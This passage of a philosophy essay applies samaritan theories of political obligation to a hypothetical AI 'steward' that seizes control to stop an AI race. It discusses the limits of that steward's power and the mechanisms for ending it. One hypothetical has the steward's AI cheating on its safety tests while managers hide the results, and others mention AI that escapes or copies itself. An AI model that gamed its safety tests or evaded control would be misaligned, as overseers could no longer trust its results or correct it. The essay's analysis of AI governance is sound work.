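One citizen seldom affects whether a state survives, but one AI developer might affect whether a race restarts. Suppose four of the five leading developers have stopped but will resume if the fifth carries on. The fifth is then in the same position as Cathy with her car keys, and the duty of rescue binds it directly, without any appeal to fairness. But the developer owes this duty to the people in danger, and the duty covers only what would restart the race, so it doesn't require following the steward's other orders.

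Now suppose that none of the five developers has stopped. Klosko (2020) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote in 1955 that people who restrict their liberty in a joint enterprise have "a right to a similar submission" from those who benefit. If nobody has submitted yet, nobody has this right. A developer whose four rivals are all still racing isn't taking advantage of anyone's restraint, so Hart's principle gives it no duty to stop first.

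The duty to rescue might still require a developer to stop, depending on where the danger comes from. Suppose there are five developers, and each one's system has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent, and if one developer stops, it falls to about 7.8 percent. Since stopping can save people whatever its rivals do, a developer can't use their dangerous systems to excuse its own. But if only the speed of the race is dangerous, and the other four would go just as fast without it, stopping alone would save nobody. The developer should then at least offer to stop if the others do, and let inspectors in so that the others can trust the offer. If a steward could halt all five on the same day, the developer would have no excuse for waiting.

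The case is harder when some developers have stopped and others have not. If three have stopped and a fourth is picking up their customers, the fourth is benefiting from their restraint, and Hart's principle gives the three a complaint against it. The fourth may reply that a fifth developer, the most reckless, will never stop. If that is true, the fourth may have a good reason to stay in the race, but hardly one to keep the profits.

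Users are more like taxpayers. Suppose the steward orders ten million people to delete an AI model from their computers, and one of them keeps her copy. She almost certainly won't restart the race. Even if she had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, which someone who adds up lives might count as eight expected deaths in a population of eight billion, no individual would face more than a one-in-a-billion risk because of her. Beth surely may not take Cathy's car even to prevent a risk a thousand times larger. If the user has a duty to delete her copy, it is probably because the others have deleted theirs.

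Fairness can support a duty to obey only if deleting the copies contributes to the rescue. If the steward could end the race by controlling five developers and leaving users alone, a user who ignored the order would not be leaving her share of the rescue to others, because the order wouldn't be part of it.

### Klosko's dilemma

Philosophers usually turn to rescue after deciding that older theories of political obligation have failed. Klosko argued in 2004 that they can't both reject those theories and rely on rescue. His examples are Wellman and David Copp. Copp compares the state to a garbage collector who sets up a service for the whole community and then asks for money. He sees nothing wrong in refusing to pay, since he would have liked to refuse the service. Yet he thinks people should support a just state because others need the security it provides.

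Klosko replies that garbage collection is a misleading example. The state's main benefits are things like defense and law and order, which people can't do without. Copp has to agree, because otherwise nobody would need rescuing. So someone who says he would rather not have these benefits is saying he would rather not have an acceptable life, and we have reason to doubt him.

Simmons has a better objection to fairness, which is that someone who wants the same protection from another source isn't taking unfair advantage of a group that forces its own version on her. But rescue theorists can't use this objection either, because they claim that only the state can provide the protection. So people have duties of both rescue and fairness if they badly need what the state provides and can get it nowhere else, and otherwise they have neither. Klosko concludes that rescue can add to the older theories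 but can't replace them.

This is a problem for Wellman's claim to have avoided the older theories, but less of a problem for his argument for coercion, which doesn't depend on their failure. It might even help a steward, which could appeal to two duties instead of one if it could prove that people were in danger and that only its control would save them.

The steward would have more trouble with people who wanted protection in a different form. Klosko notes that in the societies we are most likely to consider legitimate, people decide democratically what form protection takes, so the majority's preference rightly outweighs that of someone who wanted another. Suppose a user agrees that somebody must control advanced AI but would prefer inspectors appointed under a treaty. The steward can't tell her that she was outvoted, because there was no vote. It could answer that only its plan would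 work, but even if that were true of the plan as a whole, many of the details could be different. If a tax on chips and a tax on electricity would fund the steward's work equally well, necessity can't explain why she must pay the one the steward chose.

### Which steward?

Even if people ought to obey a steward, they would need to know which one. Under what Simmons calls the particularity requirement, a theory of political obligation has to explain why a person owes obedience to one particular ruler and not to another equally good one. This is hard to explain with general duties. John Rawls, for example, held that everyone has a natural duty to do their part in just institutions, whether or not they have agreed to. *Special Ties and Natural Duties* discusses the objection that such a duty can't explain a special allegiance to one's own country. If Britain's institutions are as just as Norway's,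 a Norwegian seems to have the same reason to support both.

Wellman answers that peace requires coordination. Everybody in Norway has to follow the same set of rules, so a person who lives there does her share by obeying Norwegian law. Her taxes might do as much good in Britain, but following British traffic rules in Oslo would be dangerous.

Suppose that an American steward and a Chinese steward, equally capable and well-meaning, both claim to be saving the world. The American steward orders a laboratory in Singapore to hand over its most advanced model for safekeeping, and the Chinese steward forbids the transfer. If each steward needed to protect only its own territory, we could at least use Wellman's answer to conclude that an American laboratory should obey the American steward and a Chinese laboratory the Chinese one. But the laboratory in Singapore is in neither territory, and both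 stewards will say that the whole world is their territory because an AI catastrophe could cross any border.

The need for one set of rules doesn't determine whose rules to follow. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but that gives them no reason to prefer the left. With an established state, this is usually already settled because people follow its rules. If most of the world's developers were already following one steward, the laboratory would have a similar reason to join them. But this would reward whichever steward made its threats first, which is one reason Buchanan wants democratic authorization to determine whose rules to follow wherever it can.

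Singapore also has its own government, whose laws people there already follow. By Wellman's reasoning, the laboratory should look to that government first. A foreign steward whose orders conflicted with Singapore's laws would bring back a little of the disorder that states are supposed to end. If both stewards and Singapore banned the same dangerous training run, the laboratory could comply without deciding whom to obey. Or a steward could ask Singapore to put its rules into law, and the laboratory would then have Wellman's ordinary reason to follow them.

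### Two patients and one seat

Renzo accepts for the sake of argument that Wellman can tie citizens to their own state, but he thinks Wellman can't tie the state to its own citizens. In his version of the car case, Amy and Diana have both had seizures, but Cathy's car can take only one passenger. Beth, a doctor, sees that Amy will survive anyway and that Diana will die without immediate treatment. The duty of rescue surely requires her to take Diana.

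A state founded on that duty should make the same choice. Italy can't impose law and order on a distant poor country, but it can send food and medicine, and people there are often in far more danger than needy Italians. Yet Italy spends most of its welfare budget on Italians, and most people think that is permissible. Renzo compares this to a third version of the case, in which Amy is Beth's daughter and Beth takes her instead of Diana. Perhaps Beth is right, but then she is acting as a mother and not as a good samaritan. Wellman needs to say what relationship between a state and its citizens could similarly justify favoring them.

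Wellman answers that helping compatriots is less of a burden overall, because compatriots help maintain the political order that benefits the contributor. Renzo replies that once the country is stable, the contributor already has that benefit and gains nothing more from keeping the remaining money at home. Wellman also says that inequality does more harm within a country. For example, a poor sharecropper's right to run for the Senate means little if his opponent owns newspapers and television stations. Renzo would limit campaign spending and send the rest of the money abroad.

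Wellman suggests that people judge what they have by what their neighbors have, so a poor person in a rich country may need more. Renzo imagines one country where the poorest people own houses but no swimming pools, and another where most people have neither a house nor a job. If comparison with neighbors mattered that much, the second country might have to help pay for the first country's pools.

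Wellman could defend only a minimal state, which keeps order and redistributes nothing. Renzo rejects this move, because a duty to help people in danger doesn't disappear when a theory can't explain why some of them should come first. It would be like telling Beth to leave both her daughter and Diana by the roadside because she can't justify choosing her daughter over Diana.

This objection is weaker against a global steward than against a state. A global steward has no compatriots to favor, and if it prevents human extinction, it saves both Amy and Diana. But the objection applies again when the steward can't protect everyone. Suppose it has enough engineers to defend ten power grids against attacks by AI, and a hundred need defending. It should start with the grids where the most lives are at risk, allowing for how hard each is to defend, even if its founders and their families live somewhere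 else.

A national steward has a weaker case than an ordinary state for favoring its own people. Renzo thinks only membership in a community, or dealings between its members, could justify a strong preference for compatriots. A state can at least try to cite a shared history, or taxes that its citizens have paid for decades. A steward that claims power only because it is rescuing people can't cite these without changing its argument. It may also have coerced foreigners in order to carry out the rescue. If an American steward closed a laboratory in Nairobi and then defended only American power grids, Kenyans could fairly object that they had borne part of the burden of a rescue that didn't protect them.

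The philosopher Dudley Knowles gives Wellman's theory a qualified defense, amending it and answering several objections, including the particularity requirement and related worries about foreigners. Another objection he answers concerns the distinction between perfect duties, which leave no choice about whom to help or when, and imperfect duties, which leave some. If duties to people in distant danger are imperfect, a national steward has some freedom to help its own citizens first. But its citizens might then claim the same freedom to help people in some way other than obeying the steward.

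Maltais agrees with Renzo that a theory like Wellman's weakens the tie between a state and its own citizens, but he thinks this improves the theory. In his view, compatriots can have political obligations to one another, and give one another some priority, so long as their country makes a meaningful effort to help needy outsiders get the essential goods that political order is meant to secure. This seems a reasonable standard for a national steward too. The steward could defend American grids first if it also helped defend Kenya's, but if it ignored Kenya altogether, even Americans might have no duty to obey it.

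### After the emergency

If Simmons is right, people would owe a steward much less obedience. Replying to Wellman in his half of Wellman and Simmons's book, he argues that duties of rescue are duties to respond to particular emergencies, and so can't support a general duty to obey the law. A man who pulls a child out of a pond doesn't take on a duty to serve as the pond's lifeguard. If a steward asked an engineer to help switch off an AI that was about to escape, she might have a duty to help, but that duty wouldn't extend to following the steward's rules about storing chips for the next 20 years.

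Wellman could say that if children fell into the pond every hour, the neighbors would have to organize shifts, and anyone who skipped hers would be leaving the work to the rest. This seems right about the pond and fairly convincing about crime, which would return quickly if policing stopped. It is less convincing about AI, because nobody knows how often an emergency would recur, and it may be hard to tell a rule that prevents one from a rule that only keeps the steward in charge. Lefkowitz (2007), in *Simmons’ Critique of Natural Duty Approaches*, finds faults in Wellman's account but rejects some of Simmons's criticisms and thinks others prove less than Simmons believes. He hopes that someone will develop a better theory of the same kind, which a steward would need if it wanted lasting obedience.

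### When rescue requires disobedience

Renzo describes an Italian who could evade his taxes and send the money to people in a much poorer country. Italy wouldn't collapse, and he would save more lives than his taxes would. Judged by rescue alone, he should evade, but fairness requires him to pay. If Wellman says he should evade, the duty to obey no longer binds every citizen. If Wellman says he should pay, Renzo thinks fairness alone explains the duty, and the samaritan theory has become a fair-play theory.

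Something similar could happen under a steward. Suppose a doctor has kept a banned AI model that diagnoses a rare infection better than any permitted one. She uses it on a computer with no outside connection and endangers nobody. It would be strange for a steward whose power comes from the duty of rescue to tell her to let a patient die. Fairness might require her to report the model and ask for an exemption, but surely she could treat the patient first.

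Wellman accepts that people can have reasons to disobey unjust laws, but the philosopher Candice Delmas thinks he overlooks that some of these reasons come from the samaritan duty itself. She argues that people may have a duty to break a law that forbids them to rescue someone. They may also have a duty to engage in civil disobedience when unjust laws or practices expose people to continuing dangers, which she calls "persistent Samaritan perils".

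Delmas goes further in her 2018 book, *A Duty to Resist*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Civil disobedience is usually open and nonviolent, and those who engage in it accept their punishment. Delmas thinks that people may sometimes have to act covertly, evade punishment or even use force. People who hid runaway slaves in the nineteenth century, for example, had to do so secretly. She also defends Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance.

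Suppose an engineer discovers that the steward's own AI has been cheating on its safety tests and her managers have hidden the results. The steward has ordered its staff to keep quiet. That order is a rule against rescue. If she is the only one who knows, her decision may matter as much as the fifth developer's. She should tell the outside inspectors, if there are any. If the steward has got rid of them, she may have to tell the public.

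How much she must risk is less clear. Delmas discusses the objection that breaking the law is too demanding to be a duty, and a duty of easy rescue can't normally require someone to spend ten years in prison. But if 50 engineers know about the tests, they can sign the same letter, which makes it harder to punish any one of them. Each engineer could then fairly expect the others to do their share, so the reasoning Wellman uses to derive a duty to obey from the duty to rescue would support a duty to disobey.

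An engineer who resists can also be wrong. If each of 5,000 employees had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of mistakenly concluding that the AI must be destroyed, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99 percent. This is a good reason to prefer disclosure to sabotage, because other people can check what she discloses. She should withhold anything that would let criminals copy the AI. *The Costs of Disobedience*, a reply to Delmas, points out that the samaritan principle has to take into account the burdens that disobedience places on others. Destroying the system could be justified if it was about to escape and nobody else could stop it in time, but not merely because she had lost confidence in her managers.

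Citizens have a reason to resist when the steward itself becomes a serious danger, for instance by training the kind of AI it forbids to everyone else or by dismantling others' means of stopping it. A tax they think is too high isn't a good enough reason. They also have to consider what would happen if they removed the steward. If the steward's AI carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a renewed race would carry 10 percent, they should try to get the steward to change its plans before they try to remove it.

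The review of Delmas's book discusses who may lead such a struggle, citing John Stuart Mill's view that people could be freed from tyranny only through their own efforts. It also suggests that those who will suffer most if resistance fails should have a large say in when it begins. If rebels blew up a data center that ran the region's hospitals, patients who had never heard of them could die. The rebels would be self-appointed rescuers too, so they would have to meet the same conditions as a steward.

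A strike by the electricians who keep the data center running would usually be a better start, because they could leave the hospitals' machines on and return to work if they proved wrong. An electrician who strikes alone may lose her wages without achieving anything, and she has no more duty to go first than a developer has to stop while its rivals are still racing. Once most of her colleagues have walked out, though, it would be unfair for her to keep working and collect overtime.

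## How far would the steward's power reach, and when would it end?

In *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority* (2025), the philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a lifeboat that is taking on water while too few of its passengers will bail. He thinks one passenger may draw a gun and order the rest to bail if she can't persuade them. But saving the boat doesn't give her general authority over the others. She can't tell them what to eat, or take money from some of them to give to the rest. In his 2013 book *The Problem of Political Authority*, Huemer says she also can't order them to pray to Poseidon or hand $50 to a friend called Sally.

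Her permission covers only a plan she has good reason to believe in, and only as much force as the plan needs. Anyone else aboard would have the same permission. But she lacks authority. Huemer takes authority to be content-independent, so a ruler who has it may enforce rules, and people must obey them, even when the rules aren't the right ones. He thinks that emergencies never create such authority and that no state has it. A state may still prevent chaos if nothing better can, but that doesn't entitle it to do everything else it would like to do. Simmons's view of emergencies limits a steward in the same way.

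A reader who commented on Huemer's essay thought the lifeboat example conceded more than Huemer realized. If you may threaten passengers to save a boat, you may presumably take a stranger's money to buy bread for someone who is starving, and it is hard to see where a libertarian would stop. Wellman makes the same concession but limits it to coercion that is necessary and imposes only a reasonable burden. How much those conditions would limit a steward depends on what it wants to do and for how long.

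### A boat that needs rowing

Renzo answers Huemer in a *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* (2013). He argues that bailing is an unusual job because each passenger can do something useful without a leader. If the passengers have to row ashore instead, they must agree on a direction, a technique and turns for resting. Sensible people will disagree about all of these, so somebody has to decide. Renzo calls this person Bob, and thinks that Bob keeps his authority even if he picks a route that turns out to be too long. No leader is infallible, so if mistakes ended a leader's authority, no leader would keep it for long. Bob still can't demand $50 for Sally. His task is to get the boat to shore, and he has no authority to give orders unrelated to it, just as an employer can't tell his staff whom to date.

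Much of AI safety is like rowing a boat together, in that people need to follow a common rule even if a slightly different one would work as well. Nobody knows exactly how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, so any limit is partly arbitrary. A developer who ignored a limit of 10²⁴ operations because 2 × 10²⁴ would probably have been just as safe would be like a passenger who insisted on rowing to his own rhythm. A samaritan can therefore allow a steward some room for error, and more than Huemer would.

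But in Renzo's example someone has appointed Bob, and the appointment defines his task. A steward that appoints itself also defines its own task. "Stop anyone from building an AI that could kill everyone" limits what the steward may order, while "Make sure that AI benefits humanity" could cover almost any order. If the task sets the scope of the authority, the steward should have to state the task narrowly and in public, and success so far wouldn't entitle it to widen the task later.

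### Two meanings of peril

Even a narrow task depends on what counts as danger. Buchanan argues that Wellman's word for it, "peril", is a problem for his argument whether it is read narrowly or broadly. If peril means a threat to physical safety, as it does for Amy, rescue justifies only a minimal state that keeps people physically secure. Wellman wants to justify a liberal state, which protects other rights too. If peril means any violation of human rights, his argument can justify a liberal state, but only with an account of which rights people have. Wellman had recommended his theory partly because it needed no such account, just the ordinary conviction that people should help someone in danger.

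On the physical reading, a steward could halt the training of a system that might kill people, or cut off an AI helping someone design a plague. It couldn't interfere with a bank whose AI refused loans to members of a religious minority. More awkwardly, it might have to let a rival company use AI to rig elections, as long as nobody was physically hurt.

On the human-rights reading, the steward could stop both the bank and the election-rigging. But it would need a list of rights and a way to rank them when they conflict, and many of the people it coerced would dispute the list. The same rights would also limit the steward. If a right to privacy allows it to stop a company from spying on customers, that right also counts against the steward spying on researchers.

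Wellman may offer a position between the two. If someone has locked Amy in a cellar, well fed and unharmed, surely Beth may take Cathy's car to get her out. So the ordinary conviction about rescue covers some grave wrongs that cause no physical injury. It weakens as the wrongs get milder, and few people would let Beth take the car to help Amy appeal against a refused loan. On this view, a steward could prevent an AI-assisted coup without becoming responsible for every injustice that involves a computer. But the boundary is unclear, and a steward that wanted more power would tend to treat milder wrongs as grave ones.

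### Sharing out the benefits

Some would-be stewards want to do more than protect people. A steward with the world's best AI might hope to end poverty. Steven Wulf, a political theorist, argues that a samaritan state cannot become a generous welfare state. He examines the most promising reasons for generosity, including rescue itself and the ideal that citizens should relate as equals. He concludes that none of them can support generous provision unless samaritan theory gives up its strong presumption in favor of individual liberty, which is its starting point.

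The car case shows why rescue alone can't justify power that reaches beyond the emergency. Beth may take Cathy's car to save Amy's life, or Cathy's sandwiches if Amy is starving, but she may not take Cathy's savings to give Amy a comfortable retirement. If Cathy's rights were weak enough to allow that, Beth wouldn't have needed an emergency to justify taking the car.

A steward may feed people who would otherwise starve, but rescue doesn't justify taxing the world to raise everyone's standard of living. The steward may give away what belongs to it, such as a cure its own AI found, but giving up what it gained by shutting down its rivals would be closer to returning what it owes than to charity. Somebody would still have to decide who got how much, and preventing a catastrophe doesn't qualify anyone to make that decision for eight billion people.

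### From training runs to conversations

A steward's power can also grow while its purpose stays the same. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has one main aim, to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, yet they defend most of the following powers as necessary for that aim. They have in mind states that have agreed to the treaty, whereas a steward would claim these powers over people who had not agreed.

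**The power to halt the largest training runs** is the easiest to defend if milder means have failed. A halt would affect a few companies, cost them mainly money, and stop the activity that creates the danger.

**Registering chips.** A ban on large training runs achieves little if nobody knows where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would trace them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. For most owners, registration would be about as burdensome as registering a car. The case for registration is weaker for smaller owners. Even Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor consumers' computers, and they aren't sure it could be done.

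**Inspecting data centers.** A register shows where chips are but not what they are doing, so for now inspectors would probably need continuing physical access. That is intrusive but has a precedent, since American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might one day do the same job with fewer visits. The steward would then have to cut back its visits, because so many would no longer be necessary.

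Better algorithms would gradually make controls on chips alone useless, so the steward has a real argument for limiting research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that such limits hold. The mildest include protected channels for whistleblowers. Others include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors, sting operations, and secure offices where phones are banned. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant research skills.

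Both conditions start to cause difficulty here. Inspecting people is more burdensome than inspecting buildings, and it might not work. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight top-end chips to develop. Eight is half the number the treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. The steward could end up watching thousands of law-abiding researchers and still miss one working in secret.

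Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If a ban and a few whistleblowers would prevent most of the research, it would be hard to justify lie detectors as necessary. An unauthorized steward would also struggle to get the same effect from a ban, because much of it would come from the law and the stigma of breaking it, and the steward can make threats but not laws that people regard as their own.

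**Restricting publication.** Nobody can recall an algorithm once it is online, so a steward might want to read papers before they appear. The United States already treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default, whoever thinks of it. Holding back a paper for a month may be a small burden on the researcher. But reviewers could also hold back a paper showing that the steward's own AI was unsafe, or that the danger had passed, and outsiders then couldn't tell whether the rescue was still justified. Necessity might justify withholding a method for cheaper training, but it can't justify withholding criticism, and the steward shouldn't decide which is which. Scher warns that bad actors could use such mechanisms for political repression and to suppress legitimate research.

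Scher and colleagues hoped that stopping AI development early would avoid most of the need to govern how people use AI. They warned in 2025 that controls on training are no longer enough once someone has trained an AI that could cause catastrophic harm when used, or do much of the work of improving AI. Companies have made a lot of progress toward automating AI research since then, so a steward has a stronger case for controlling use today than it would have had a year ago. It could use automated filters to look for forbidden research in what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer. Running a model takes few chips, so the filters would have to cover nearly all AI chips to give much assurance.

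A student's essays and a patient's questions about her symptoms would pass through the same filters. It might be reasonable to make people put up with that if the filters reported only attempts to build dangerous AI or weapons. But once the filters exist, the steward could add a forbidden subject in an afternoon. If it used them to block political criticism, or advice it thought unwise, it would be going beyond what any danger from AI required.

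The steward must justify each of these powers by the risk it removes, not by the whole risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, that control over training runs and chips cuts it to 3 percent, that adding limits on research cuts it to 2 percent, and that adding filters cuts it to 1.8 percent. The steward must then justify the filters by the last 0.2 percentage points. The burdens also add up. One researcher might lose her spare chips, her privacy and her freedom to publish, and these losses may be unreasonable together even if each is reasonable alone.

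These figures would also change from year to year. As algorithms improved, control over large data centers would remove less of the risk and control over people would remove more. Even a steward that took only the power it needed might therefore take more every year.

### The rescue that never finishes

Beth brings Cathy's car back in the evening, but a state's rescue never ends, because the danger would return if the police and courts stopped working. Wellman can accept this, since a state stays justified as long as it meets his conditions. But a long rescue differs from a short one. If Amy's kidneys fail, she will need dialysis several times a week for years. Beth may take Cathy's car the first time, if nothing else will get Amy to the hospital. By the second month Beth should have found another way, and if there isn't one, the town should arrange transport, with Cathy having as much say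 as anyone else.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) offers a way to think about whether AI is more like a seizure or like kidney failure. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He gives the example of a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

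Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to do it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

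Some vulnerabilities end when a protective technology arrives, but others may be permanent. If anyone could make a bomb at home, the only general protection would be what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which means intercepting nearly everyone who starts to prepare an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer if it sees something suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He argues that states might have to build such a system in advance, because they could have only days to act once the dangerous discovery became public. Until then, he says, they could leave most of it switched off.

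A race to build superintelligence belongs to a different category in Bostrom's scheme, in which a few powerful parties have reasons to do something destructive. The remedy for this category is strong global governance. Better domestic surveillance might not help, and it could make conflict between states worse. So today's AI race gives a steward some reason to control a few companies and states, but no reason to make everyone wear a camera. That could change if dangerous AI became cheap enough for individuals to build at home, and the steady fall in the computation required is the best reason to fear that it will. But reliable alignment methods, or good defenses against misaligned AI, might remove the vulnerability.

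According to Bostrom, one superpower could in theory prevent devastation from this danger by becoming dominant and imposing order on everyone else in an emergency. This doesn't establish that a steward should do so, because he deliberately leaves open whether it would be desirable overall. He also says that the power to stabilize the world need not come by fully legitimate means.

Bostrom also raises objections to his own proposals. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and people who thought everything they said was recorded might become bland and cautious. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Even a system that is mostly switched off would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism". Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve each use, and that a careful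 project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and stresses the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

The samaritan principle supports another objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Beth may take Cathy's car today to prevent a seizure next month, but she may not keep it in her garage for years in case a neighbor falls ill. A steward that has evidence about a particular kind of AI is like Beth in the first case, while one that wants permanent surveillance because some future invention might be a black ball is like Beth in the second. That possibility may well be a good reason for legislatures to prepare, but it isn't a reason for someone to take control without asking them.

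A permanent danger would give the steward more years of work, but it would also weaken the steward's excuse for acting without authorization. The excuse was that there was no time to get it, and a danger that lasts 50 years leaves time for a dozen elections.

### When to return the car

If the samaritan principle allows only what is necessary to save people from serious peril without unreasonable burden, the permission ends when any of these conditions no longer holds. If a rival has overtaken the steward and the steward's plan can no longer work, the steward has no more right to its powers than Beth has to drive around in Cathy's car after Amy has died.

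The danger may pass. Whether the steward should then give up control depends on how dangerous the world would be without it, which may be very different from how dangerous the world is under its control. The steward can claim that its control is the reason each year has been quiet, and it may be right. But it should keep control only if the risk that would follow its departure would have been large enough to justify taking control in the first place.

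Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last until the danger is no longer catastrophic. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. A globally monitored project could then go ahead carefully. They add that world leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first. States that have agreed to a treaty may add such conditions, but a steward may not add unemployment, because unemployment would never have justified its seizure of control. Similarly, Amy's need for a job would not entitle Beth to keep the car once Amy is safely in the hospital.

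An authorized body may become able to take over from the steward. Similarly, when the ambulance arrives, Beth should let the paramedics take Amy, even if she thinks she drives better than they do. The steward can't demand a perfect replacement, but it also can't ignore differences in competence, because even a small increase in the risk of extinction would matter enormously. If the new body is inexperienced, the sensible course is to lend it engineers and hand over one power at a time. If the steward waits until the new body is as competent as it is, the handover could never happen, particularly if the steward employs all the experts.

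The burdens may also become unreasonable while the danger continues. A ban on publishing that is a nuisance in its first months may be intolerable after 20 years, and so may a delay to medical AI. It is hard to believe that the steward would then have to let everybody die, including the people who bear these burdens. More often it would have to change the rescue, for instance by exempting medical systems or paying researchers to work on something safer. The cost condition is more likely to end particular powers, such as the ban on publishing, than all of the steward's control at once.

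To leave, the steward would have to stop giving orders, return the chips, delete its files on researchers, and either dismantle its filters or give them to a body that people have authorized to run them. If it kept the only superintelligence, it could take power again, as Beth could take the car again if she returned it but kept a spare key.

### Who else could say that it is over?

Rulers are seldom the first to notice when they are no longer needed. One solution is to require higher-level approval the longer a halt lasts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends letting any member of staff who fears an imminent and extreme risk trigger an initial halt, and requiring approval from increasingly senior people for longer pauses. The same idea could apply outside a single project. An engineer might be able to stop a system for an hour, and a company might be able to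 stop it for a few days, but a halt of several months would need a government's approval, and one lasting years would need a legislature's approval or a treaty.

Another is an expiry date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that an agreement limiting the computation used for AI should end after five years. Meanwhile, states would set up an organization to judge whether the limits could safely be relaxed, considering the risks of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. Five years may suit states that have consented, but it seems far too long for a steward that nobody chose. The proposal also suggests that some limits might not need such a judgment. For example, a rule against AI that can copy itself without human help would target the danger directly, so there would be less need to review later whether the rule was still necessary.

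Legislatures could appoint the judges, including those in countries that the steward had coerced. Companies that would profit from a new race should have no vote, and neither should contractors whose income depends on the old emergency. If five judges each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the danger is over, and any one of them can end the rescue, the chance of ending it too early is 41 percent. Requiring three votes lowers that chance to less than 1 percent. A majority rule would also make it harder for one nervous judge to prolong the rescue. The judges' errors won't be independent if they all rely on the steward's reports, so they would need their own inspectors.

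Existing law offers only a partial model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveys 40 laws and other instruments to see who may halt what. The European Union's AI Act allows both an overseer assigned by the system's user and national market surveillance authorities to halt an AI system. Utah's AI law gives no one the power to halt anything, and neither does a voluntary commitment by six companies to several layers of controls and audits.

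Judges who wanted to remove a steward might face an organization stronger than any police force they could send. The steward's power would be easier to end if it expired by default. Several outside bodies could each hold a digital key, and the steward's data centers would shut down unless enough of these bodies renewed their permission each month. If every key were required, a government might use its key for blackmail, so the system should require only a majority.
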